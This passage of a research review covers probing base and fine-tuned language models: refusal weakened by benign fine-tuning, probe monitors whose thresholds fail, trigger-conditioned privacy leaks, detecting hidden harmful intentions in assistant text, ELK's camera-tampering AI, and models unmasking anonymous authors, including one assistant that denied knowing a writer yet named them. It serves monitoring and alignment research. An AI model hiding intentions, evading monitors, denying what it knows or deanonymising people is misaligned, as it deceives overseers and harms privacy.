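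Post-training strengthened the feed-forward blocks' push towards refusal in all 18 pairs, but did not consistently improve the detection of harmful requests. The push also moved to later layers. The last quarter of the network contributed 64 per cent of it in the typical tuned model, up from 23 per cent in the base model. The main comparison used chat templates for the tuned models only, but the push also grew in all six pairs tested on identical input. This suggests that base models recognise harmful requests and post-training connects that recognition to refusal, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that the refusal direction changes while the truth direction stays the same.

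*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar pattern for moral judgment more broadly. A three-dimensional subspace that represents moral distinctions forms and stabilises during pretraining. Post-training rotates it once, by about 40 degrees, and doesn't change it further. In OLMo, moral judgments depended more on this subspace as the researchers included more of its dimensions, but refusals depended on little beyond a single dimension for harm.

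Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such models stop representing the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They trained probes on eight aligned chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

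At the last token of the request, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of the harmful requests. The results differed at the last token of the chat template, where the model begins its answer. The table gives the median share of the original model's d′ that remained after fine-tuning, for versions with weakened refusal and versions with unchanged refusal.

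| Probe or test | End of request, weakened | End of request, unchanged | End of template, weakened | End of template, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for the request's length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

In Laubrock's authorship study, too, probes still worked on the text but lost accuracy where the answer forms. In the versions with weakened refusal, refitting the probes recovered nearly half of the loss at the end of the template. So fine-tuning had partly rearranged the information there and partly made it harder for any linear probe to recover.

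The length probe in the last row of the table is a control. Length has nothing to do with harm, but this probe also got worse at the end of the template, so fine-tuning disturbs this position in general. Only the harmfulness probe closely followed the change in behaviour. Across the 138 versions, its remaining separation had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise in harmful compliance. Within a single model, the requests it complied with had moved furthest towards the harmless ones. Cao and colleagues don't claim that this movement causes the weaker refusals, and it could be a by-product of the model preparing a different answer.

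The near-perfect AUROC depends on the test set. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could partly rely on differences in style. On requests from collections not used to train the probe, the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.96 even in the original models. It was 0.67 to 0.93 when the harmless requests were written to look harmful. The evidence against erasure is strong, but "harmful" has a narrower meaning here than the near-perfect AUROC suggests.

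### Privacy judgments

In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can damage a representation as well as the behaviour that depends on it. They studied contextual privacy, which means judging whether a piece of information is appropriate to share in a given setting. For example, an assistant booking a medical appointment may need to tell the clinic about its user's illness, but shouldn't tell the user's employer. All the models they fine-tuned had already been trained as assistants, although the paper calls them "base" models.

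The researchers wrote two sets of 3,000 office-assistant dialogues with the same requests. In the first set, the assistant freely used any information it had access to, while in the second it asked for permission first. Neither set contained a privacy violation. On PrivacyLens, a test of 493 disclosure scenarios, training on the first set reduced models' accuracy by an average of 70.2 per cent of its original value, and by as much as 98.1 per cent in GPT-4o-mini. Training on the second set reduced it by less than 1.5 per cent. On a test of whether models reveal facts from earlier conversations, the first set caused a drop of about 15 per cent.

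Accuracy fell drastically, but the exact size of the largest drops is uncertain. The paper reports a relative drop of 98.1 per cent, which would take accuracy from about 90 per cent to below 2, but it also describes a fall to between 6 and 12 per cent.

Ordinary public data had milder effects. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on empathetic conversations lowered its accuracy on PrivacyLens by 24.3 per cent, and fine-tuning it on customer-support dialogues lowered it by 17.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on school mathematics had almost no effect. After training on the empathetic and customer-support data, scores changed by at most 2 per cent on a test of harmful agent tasks and did not fall on a test of common sense, so a developer who ran only those two tests would have missed the drop in PrivacyLens accuracy.

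The evidence for the claim about representations comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 50 scenarios. Goel and colleagues first measured at each layer how much the model favoured a privacy-preserving answer over one that leaked information. The original model came to favour the safe answer in its late layers. The fine-tuned model showed almost no preference through most of the network and then favoured the leak. Goel and colleagues also subtracted the mean activation on leaky answers from the mean on safe ones in each model and compared the resulting vectors. The vectors diverged sharply from about layer 25 of 32 and had a cosine similarity of −0.75 in the last layer. The corresponding vectors for common-sense questions stayed closely aligned throughout.

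Goel and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overwrites privacy norms in the late layers. The cosine of −0.75 they measured there shows a large change, but it is not evidence of erasure. If a direction reverses completely, a refitted probe works as well as before, even though a frozen probe ranks every case backwards. The last layers also prepare the output, so a model that now prefers the leaky answer would probably have different activations there even if it still recognised the violation. A more direct test would be to refit a probe at each layer to predict whether a disclosure is appropriate, as Cao and colleagues did for harmful requests.

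Goel and colleagues also trained models to use information freely only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The models leaked more when the trigger was present but protected privacy normally otherwise, which suggests that the two behaviours can exist in the same weights. These models must have kept whatever they need for sound privacy judgments, although models trained only on the freer dialogues might not have.

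We should expect some drift in the activations after any fine-tuning. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found that fine-tuning left a trace that probes could detect from the first layer with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00, whatever the training data contained. The common-sense comparison in *Privacy Collapse* makes a purely general disturbance unlikely. A comparison with the model that learned to ask permission would be more informative, because that model received the same amount of training on the same requests but kept its privacy judgments.

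### Political leaning

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined political leaning in Llama 3.1 8B. The base model often continued political sentences in a partisan voice. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" as the conservative think tank itself would, and "The ACLU fights for" as the civil liberties group would. The post-trained model described each organisation from the outside and listed its positions. On contested policies, it usually gave arguments from several sides.

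Tam draws on an earlier probe that separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.935. The probe was trained on the post-trained model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and its result is the clearest evidence in the study that post-training had not erased the distinction between the parties.

Tam then used the same probe to score 84 unfinished sentences in both models. Scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the post-trained one, and the standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07. Tam's interpretation is that post-training compresses the partisan signal. But the probe was trained on the post-trained model, and Tam notes in a footnote that the base model's scores therefore shouldn't be read as partisan. A probe trained on the base model could show more or less compression.

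The prompt format could also explain some of the difference. The post-trained model often began a new sentence instead of finishing the one in the prompt, which suggests that it received the prompts in a chat template. If Tam recorded the activations at the end of the template, every prompt would have ended with the same tokens, which alone would make the activations more similar.

To look for political content in more detail, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Five features responded to partisan themes in the tweets, such as attacks on President Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. On the 84 prompts, these features were occasionally active in the base model and never in the post-trained one. Adding two of them to the activations made the base model's text partisan, while the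 post-trained model's text stayed balanced.

Tam's conclusion that post-training cut the link between partisan representations and the text is probably too strong. In Tam's earlier work, pushing the post-trained model's activations along the full partisan direction reversed its stance on some prompts, so the link still exists for a large enough push. At the highest strength in the new experiment, the single features moved the partisan score by about 1.3 to 1.5, compared with 12 for the full direction. The result is consistent with a model that needs a stronger push before it writes partisan text. It also comes from one model, post-trained with SFT and DPO but no RL, and other recipes may have different effects.

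### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

A monitor raises an alarm when a probe's score crosses a threshold that the developer picks. After the model is updated, a frozen probe can still rank harmful requests above harmless ones even when its old threshold has become useless.

Suppose harmless requests have a mean score of 0 and harmful requests a mean score of 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 misses about 0.1 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags about 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Fine-tuning then lowers the mean for harmful requests to 3.2 and leaves the scores of harmless requests unchanged. The AUROC is still 0.988, but the threshold now misses 42 per cent of harmful requests. Lowering it to 1.64 would reduce the misses to 6 per cent but wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless requests.

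This is close to what Cao and colleagues measured at the end of the chat template. In the versions with weakened refusal, the old threshold missed a median of 39 per cent of harmful requests, although the AUROC never fell below 0.981. The threshold flagged no harmless requests in any version, so an operator who checked only for false alarms would not have noticed the problem. Where a monitor reads activations can matter as much as how well its developer trained it, since the same kind of probe missed at most 3 per cent of harmful requests when it read activations at the end of the request.

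Training can also shift all the scores together. If it lowered every score in the example by 3, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold would miss half of the harmful requests. Lee and colleagues found that frozen probes largely kept their ranking after fine-tuning that removed refusals, but the old threshold's accuracy was at most 60 per cent in 49 of 72 tests.

A threshold can fail on an unchanged model if the requests change. In the original chat models that Cao and colleagues started from, the probe at the end of the request flagged only 27 to 51 per cent of harmful requests from unfamiliar collections. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a probe for whether a model complies with an instruction. Across 20 subject areas, a probe from one area ranked cases in another with an AUROC of at least 0.79. But a threshold set for a 5 per cent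 false-alarm rate in one area produced a median rate of 7 per cent in the others, and more than 26 per cent in the worst cases.

Setting a new threshold takes much less work than training a new probe, because it requires only harmless requests. The developer runs a sample of them through the updated model and picks the score that only 5 per cent exceed. The developer still needs some harmful examples to measure how many harmful requests the new threshold misses. The harmless sample also has to resemble the monitor's real traffic. When Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5 per cent false alarms on harmless prompts from one collection, it gave too many on another collection's safe prompts, which were written to sound dangerous.

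## Hidden intentions behind ordinary text

Using a probe requires access to a model's activations, but another method needs only the text an assistant has written. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used a base model to calculate how probable an assistant's text would be given different secret intentions.

The experiment builds on work by Cloud and colleagues on "subliminal learning". They told an assistant that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on the lists developed the same preference, although the numbers have no visible connection to owls. The lists must therefore contain some trace of the instruction, and Amram tested whether a base model can detect it.

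### Scoring one answer under two descriptions

Amram gave Olmo 3 7B Instruct a secret instruction in its system prompt, the text placed before a conversation. One instruction said that the assistant loved owls and should fill its answers with that love. Another said that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, "so act helpful, harmless, and honest". The assistant answered each of 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change, four times.

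A word filter removed answers that mentioned animals, trains, harm or secrets. Olmo, without the secret instruction, then removed any it judged harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's. The secret wish to harm didn't change the assistant's visible behaviour. On prompts that made harm easy, 5.8 per cent of its replies were harmful with or without the instruction.

The Olmo 3 base model then scored each remaining answer x to a question q twice. Each time, the prompt was a plain transcript that opened with a one-paragraph description of the assistant. Description A might say that the assistant secretly wants to harm the user, and description B only that it reads messages and replies. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

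Λ(x) = log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q)

A positive score means the answer is more probable under A. Amram adds the scores when there are several answers. The method involves no training or labelled examples.

For example, one user asked about a group member who had done little work. The secretly harmful assistant suggested a private talk and a fair solution. A version with a secret wish to become the user's closest friend suggested raising the matter politely with the team. With the harm description as A and the friendship description as B, the first answer scored +0.7, meaning it was about twice as probable under the harm description. The second scored −1.4, meaning it was about four times as probable under the friendship description. Amram could not see any secret intention in either answer.

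### Why many weak signals are enough

A single answer contains little evidence. Suppose the two kinds of text differ in mean score by m and the scores for each kind have a standard deviation of s, so that d′ = m/s. If the scores are independent, the sums of k scores differ by km on average, but the standard deviation of each sum is only √k · s. Adding k scores therefore multiplies d′ by √k.

Scores for single number sequences separated the owl-lover from a train-lover with an AUROC of 0.62, a d′ of about 0.43. For 30 sequences, d′ should be √30 × 0.43, or about 2.37, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.95, and Amram measured 0.96. The table compares more measured results with this formula. The last two columns show how well post-trained models did when Amram asked them directly, also over 30 texts.

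| Comparison | Base model, 1 text | Formula, 30 texts | Base model, 30 texts | Olmo Instruct, asked | GPT-4.1, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no instruction, answers | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship, answers | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.88 | at most 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Owls or trains, answers | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Owls or trains, numbers | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
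| Owls or eagles, numbers | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Owls or no instruction, numbers | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Amram asked a model directly which assistant had written a text, showing it the text and the two candidate instructions. The score was the difference in log probability between the letters "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the candidates. Amram also summed these scores over 30 texts, so that summing didn't give the base model an advantage.

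Summing also magnifies a consistent mistake. An AUROC of about 0.35 on single sequences would be enough to produce Olmo Instruct's 0.02 in the last row. Reversing its answers would give 0.98, but someone without labelled examples couldn't know to reverse them.

### What the assistant's own probabilities contain

Olmo Instruct separated the texts best of all when Amram used its probabilities instead of asking it a question. Amram put the real secret instruction in the system prompt, measured the log probability of each answer, and subtracted its log probability under the alternative. A single answer gave an AUROC of 0.97 for secret harm against no instruction, compared with 0.62 for the base model, and about 0.87 for secret harm against secret friendship, compared with 0.58. Ten answers were enough for perfect separation in both cases. The information was therefore still in the model's weights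 after post-training, even though it was missing from the model's answers.

The high scores are partly guaranteed because Olmo Instruct wrote the texts under these same instructions. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can separate the texts better than the ratio of the probabilities that produced them, though the filters make this slightly inexact here. But when Amram replaced the real instructions with the vaguer "hidden harmful intention" and "hidden benevolent intention", Olmo Instruct still separated secret harm from secret friendship with an AUROC of 0.97 over 30 answers. The base model, with matching descriptions, scored only 0.56.

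"In the weights" has a weaker meaning here than in the probe studies. The ratio is calculated outside the network from two separate runs with different prompts, so the model may never represent, in any single run, that a hostile assistant wrote the text. Probing its activations while it judges an answer could test this.

The experiment also doesn't show that post-training caused the poor answers. The 0.94 and the 0.36 come from different models and different methods. Amram scored texts with the base model but asked only post-trained models the direct question, which a base model might answer just as badly. Olmo Instruct's own probabilities work so well that the difference in method probably explains more of the gap than the difference in training.

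### What the descriptions detect

The result for secret harm against no instruction may have little to do with harm. Amram replaced the harm description with one that mentioned only an unspecified "hidden intention", and the AUROC was still 0.95. The same description perfectly separated owl-loving answers from uninstructed ones, although the owl instruction contains nothing hidden. The description seems mostly to detect that the assistant had received some special instruction.

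Comparing secret harm with secret friendship is a stricter test, because both assistants had a secret and the same order to behave well. The base model told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.88, but this could be because the friendly answers were warmer. When Amram compared a "hidden harmful intention" with the neutral description, the Olmo base model did not rank the harmful answers above the friendly ones (AUROC 0.43). Repeating the experiment with Qwen2.5 gave 0.70.

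In other tests the method failed or became much weaker:

- In number sequences, the base model could not separate secret harm from secret friendship (0.52 over 30 sequences). Asking the models directly didn't work either.
- When the instruction also forbade the assistant to mention its animal, the AUROC for owls against eagles in written answers fell from 0.82 to 0.56. Olmo Instruct's own probabilities still separated them well, so the answers differed in ways the base model missed. In number sequences, the base model still reached 0.70.
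- When Amram generated new answers from milder instructions, such as "Your favorite animal is the owl", the AUROC for owls against trains fell to between 0.59 and 0.77.

Given 30 answers and six candidate instructions instead of two, the base model picked the right instruction 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by chance. Amram had to leave out any description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, because the base model picks it for almost anything a post-trained assistant writes.

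The scores also overstate the evidence. For single answers, a score typically had to be multiplied by about 0.3 to match the real strength of the evidence. A score of 3 should mean odds of 20 to 1, but with that correction the odds are about 2.5 to 1. Amram could correct the scores using sample answers from the same assistant under each candidate instruction, but not using samples from a different model.

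### Reading another developer's model

Base models can also detect instructions given to an assistant from another model family. Over 30 of Olmo's answers, the Qwen2.5 base model distinguished those written under a secret instruction to cause harm from those written with no instruction, with an AUROC of 0.82. Qwen2.5 Instruct reached only 0.61, even though it was given the exact secret instruction. On Qwen's answers, the Olmo base model did about as well as Qwen's own base model, while Olmo Instruct reached 0.73.

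Amram suggests that base models resemble each other because they learn the same task from similar text, while each developer post-trains differently. If so, post-training makes a model's probabilities a better guide to its own writing and a worse guide to other assistants' writing. But the prompt formats also differed, and the base model's advantage was not consistent. At distinguishing secret harm from secret friendship in Qwen's answers, the Olmo base model scored 0.68 and Olmo Instruct scored 0.66.

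### The persona selection model

Amram presents these results as a test of the theory in Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). To predict stories, speeches and forum posts, a base model has to learn how people and characters of many kinds behave. According to the theory, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, "the Assistant", whose traits largely determine how the post-trained model behaves.

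The formal statement of the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. An example makes characters who would give that answer more probable and others less so. This resembles Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) · P(answer | character)

Suppose a model initially gives a malicious Assistant a probability of 1 per cent and a competent one 99 per cent. A malicious programmer writes insecure code half the time, and a competent one 1 per cent of the time. The probability of the malicious character rises to 34 per cent after one example of insecure code and 96 per cent after two. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code start saying in unrelated conversations that they wish to harm people. Amram's scoring applies the same reasoning to finished text, with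 the descriptions as candidate characters.

The theory doesn't rule out new abilities, and Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. One of their experiments fits it poorly. They wrote a user message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the message. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave each result about 50 per cent. Post-training blurred the distinction between the coin flip the user was describing and the Assistant's preferences, which should have had no influence on the result.

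Amram's results support the part of the theory that says a base model has learned links between descriptions of a character and small habits of writing, and that some of those links still hold in the assistant's text. The results don't support the strongest version, in which the base model accounts for everything the assistant does, because the assistant's own probabilities were far more informative than the base model's. A simpler theory would also predict the results. If post-training leaves most of the model's responses to context roughly unchanged, similar instructions will have similar effects before and after it, whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to a character.

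The intentions also came from a prompt, while the theory is mainly about training. Amram came closer to testing training by fine-tuning copies of Olmo Instruct on the filtered answers and sampling them with no secret instruction. The base model separated copies trained on secretly harmful answers from control copies with an AUROC of 0.94. But the copies trained on harmful answers behaved no more harmfully than the controls, so they may have learned only a style of writing. It is harder for an audit to find an objective that a developer has trained into a model.

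### Naming the author of an unsigned text

If base models can detect a secret instruction from small habits of writing, they might also recognise individual people. Recognising the writer helps a model predict text, because writers differ in the words they choose. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported R. P. Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name. These results show that a model's log loss contains information about authorship, but they don't show that a general base model can name a writer.

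The reports that base models can identify an author from a text are anecdotal. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, reportedly used the GPT-4 base model as a writing assistant and found that it identified him from his draft. Someone else gave the largest Llama 3.1 base model a blog post followed by "Author:", and it produced the blogger's pseudonym. It also added letters to the pseudonym that the blogger had once used on a subscription form, which suggests that it had memorised pages from the blog.

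Users call this ability "truesight". The blog post *Truesight* describes the evidence as mostly anecdotal and lists what a proper test would have to exclude, such as names in the text, distinctive formatting and memorised passages. It also recommends comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options, because an assistant may decline to guess about a person even when it could.

Similar stories about assistants show that the ability isn't limited to base models. The journalist Kelsey Piper describes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* how Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished writing, including text from her schooldays. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that 150-word excerpts were enough. Semafor's Tom Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book, but that is weaker evidence because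 the book may have been in the model's training data. The post *claude knows who you are* reports that Claude denied knowing who the writer was but reliably named them from their text.

In a controlled test of assistants, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the models could not have memorised who wrote them. With no list of candidates and no web access, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22 per cent. The strongest models also matched trained detectors at telling AI from human prose.

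Success depended heavily on a model's familiarity with the writer. Desai and colleagues asked models to rate their familiarity with each person from 0 to 3, given only the person's name. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of none of the reviews by people it rated 0, and 76 per cent of those by people it rated 3. More reasoning helped most with slightly familiar writers. On Reddit comments by such users, its accuracy rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 38 per cent at the highest.

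The models used subject matter as well as style to identify authors. Given the full text, Opus 5.5 correctly named an author for 76 per cent of 34 recent papers. When it was given only the title and abstract and asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, one of them was an author in 53 per cent of cases. With five keywords, the figure was 12 per cent. On a separate set of private reviews, paraphrasing the text to disguise the writer's style cut accuracy from about 41 to 15 per cent.

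Post-training clearly doesn't erase the ability to recognise familiar writers, but it could weaken or improve this ability, since Desai and colleagues tested no base models. The available comparisons of base and post-trained models measure other abilities. Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether a model recognises its own writing, and Laubrock tested whether it can tell a human author from an AI. *AuthBench* (2026) evaluates base and instruction-tuned models on matching texts by the same author, with a study of the effects of post-training planned for a later version.

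The claim that base models are better at recognising authors than their post-trained versions still rests on anecdotes, because nobody seems to have tested it directly. To do so, researchers could give a base model and its post-trained version the same unpublished texts and the same plain prompt, then compare the probabilities the models assign to a fixed list of names.

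## Getting correct labels from a base model without human labels

The tests described so far required someone to know the right answers. An overseer will also want to find out what a model knows about questions that people can't answer reliably, so nobody has correct labels to train on.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The AI that operates the vault predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and chooses a sequence whose video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video accurately, the AI would have to represent the tampering, although the video doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge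 means getting the AI to report such facts.

Training the AI on questions about cases simple enough for people to judge may not make it answer truthfully in harder ones, because it could learn to answer in two different ways. It could become a "direct translator", which reports what the AI represents about the vault, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so training on those cases may produce either. If the AI later tampers with the camera so that a missing diamond appears safe, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

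Labelling mistakes give the simulator a lower loss than the translator. If people label 1,000 videos and a trick fools them in 20, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 980.

Post-training with human supervision has the same weakness. If raters share a false belief, an answer that repeats it will earn more reward than one that corrects it. A base model is an attractive starting point because nobody has rewarded it for pleasing a judge, but it isn't neutral. Its training text is full of human beliefs, including false ones, and Huang and Cai found plenty of sycophancy before post-training.

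### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train a base model on labels it produces itself. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, warns that standard post-training may teach models "to tell us what we want to hear even if it's wrong". The paper's method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of unlabelled statements and searches for True and False labels that fit together according to the base model.

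It measures the fit by mutual predictability. The base model receives all the other statements with their labels and gives a probability for the label of the remaining one. ICM does this for every statement and adds up the logs:

M = Σ log p(label of statement i | statement i, all other statements and their labels)

If the labels follow a concept the model already has, such as truth, each label is easy to predict from the rest. But labels that are all the same are easy to predict too. ICM therefore adds simple consistency rules. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem can't both be right if they end in different numbers. With I as the number of contradictions, the full score is

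U = αM − I

Here is an example with four statements and made-up probabilities:

- A: Mount Kenya is higher than Mont Blanc.
- B: Mont Blanc is higher than Mount Kenya.
- C: The Danube is longer than the Rhine.
- D: The Thames is longer than the Seine.

A and C are true. A and B contradict each other, and exactly one of them must be true. The table shows the scores, using α = 1, for four of the 16 possible sets of labels.

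| Labels for A, B, C, D | Probability of each label given the rest | M | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False (correct) | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| False, True, False, True (reversed) | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, True, True, False (no pattern) | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The correct labels score highest. The reversed labels also follow a pattern, but the model predicts them less well because they call false statements "True". Labelling everything "True" is the most predictable option and scores lower only because of the contradiction, which the formula counts once in each order.

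The penalty is often too weak by itself. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, and at that weight "all True" would win this example with a score of −12.3 against −21.1. They found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly:

1. Label a few statements at random, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a statement, which may already have a label. Unlabelled statements that share a consistency rule with labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
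3. Give it the label that the base model finds most probable in view of all the others.
4. If this causes a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two statements and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by some amount d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and falls during the search.
6. Return to step 2.

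Suppose the random start labels B True, and the search then reaches A and labels it True. It has to choose between A and B, and it keeps A because that combination scores higher, which corrects the earlier mistake. The last rule also helps the search leave a bad start. When a change lowers U by 1, the rule keeps it with probability 0.90 if T is 10, but only 0.37 if T is 1. On TruthfulQA, starting with entirely wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately.

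### Results with and without human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three kinds of judgement: whether a solution to a GSM8K grade-school maths problem is right, whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is right, and which of two Alpaca replies is more helpful and harmless. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the resulting labels, using the 8B model for GSM8K and the 70B model for the other two. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "reference labels" are the correct answers for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and one person's judgement of each pair for Alpaca.

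| Task | Base model, no examples | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

ICM also did far better than contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method that fits a truth probe without labels by requiring opposite scores for a statement and its negation. CCS reached 67, 63 and 53 per cent on the three tasks. In another test, models had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached about 80 per cent, the same as training on correct labels, while five human annotators scored 60 per cent.

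The consistency rule used on TruthfulQA leaked information about the correct answers, which makes the result less impressive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, explain that the rule forces two answers to the same question to have the same label exactly when their correct labels match. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong. A model that confidently labels London as incorrect therefore gets the other three labels right from the rule alone.

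ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the base model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. ICM labelled 6,000 of nearly 400,000 comparisons in Anthropic's production data. They trained a reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest, and trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0 per cent on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while a model trained on human labels scored 72.2 per cent. They then trained one assistant with each of these two reward models. The assistant trained without human labels won 60 per cent of direct comparisons with the other.

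Claude 3.5 Sonnet's production reward model judged those comparisons, so they measure how well the assistant meets Anthropic's existing standard. They can't show that the assistant knows or reports more than human raters could check. Both assistants were also much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had far more training and won 92 per cent of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

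A revised version of the paper reports that, with 5,000 comparisons, ICM slightly outperformed human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse on average for Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most reward models were close to chance, while Claude 4 Sonnet trained on human labels reached 66 per cent. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what the base model already knows, and expect ICM to do better than human labels once models far exceed human ability at a task.

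### Starting from a base model or a chat model

On all three main tasks, ICM with a base model beat the corresponding Llama chat model answering without examples. Training on labels from GPT-4o, a much more capable post-trained model, also gave worse results than ICM. On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels were about as useful as one person's. Wen and colleagues suggest that human post-training data may limit how well chat models judge helpfulness.

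Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, made a similar comparison for moral judgements with four base models and their chat versions. When the models answered the questions directly, the chat versions did better, by about 8 percentage points in the Llama family. But ICM labels from the base models were at least 81 per cent correct on Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, and were more accurate than the chat models' answers even when the chat models had many human-labelled examples in the prompt. The gain varied with the type of question. In Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 67 to 96 per cent on common-sense morality but only from 49 to 60 per cent on questions about which outcome is more pleasant.

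Their third test used questions about whether people of 213 identities have various human rights. The error rate was 12.0 per cent for base models, 9.9 per cent for chat models and 4.1 per cent for ICM.

These comparisons don't establish that a base model is the better starting point, because the method changed along with the model. ICM uses a whole set of statements and often a consistency rule, which a prompted chat model lacks. Neither study reports running ICM on a chat model, so a large part of the advantage could come from ICM's search. The results do show that a base model's plain answers can greatly understate what it can distinguish, as they did with negated sentences.

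### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which components of ICM matter. They scored each method by how much it closes the gap between a base model given no examples and one given correctly labelled examples. If those two baselines score 50 and 70 per cent, a method that scores 65 per cent has closed 75 per cent of the gap.

Just showing the model examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought accuracy to within one point of its level with correct labels. The model seems to learn from the examples what the task is and which words to answer with, even when the labels are useless. On GSM8K, accuracy stopped at about 61 per cent with random labels, compared with 68 per cent with correct ones.

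Bootstrapping closed most of the remaining gap without a score or a search. The base model first labels some statements without examples. Four labelled True and four labelled False become the examples for labelling a new batch, and 128 labelled statements from that batch become the examples for the test. With the consistency rules applied between rounds, bootstrapping closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on the labels instead of putting them in the prompt, the method closed 91 to 99 per cent.

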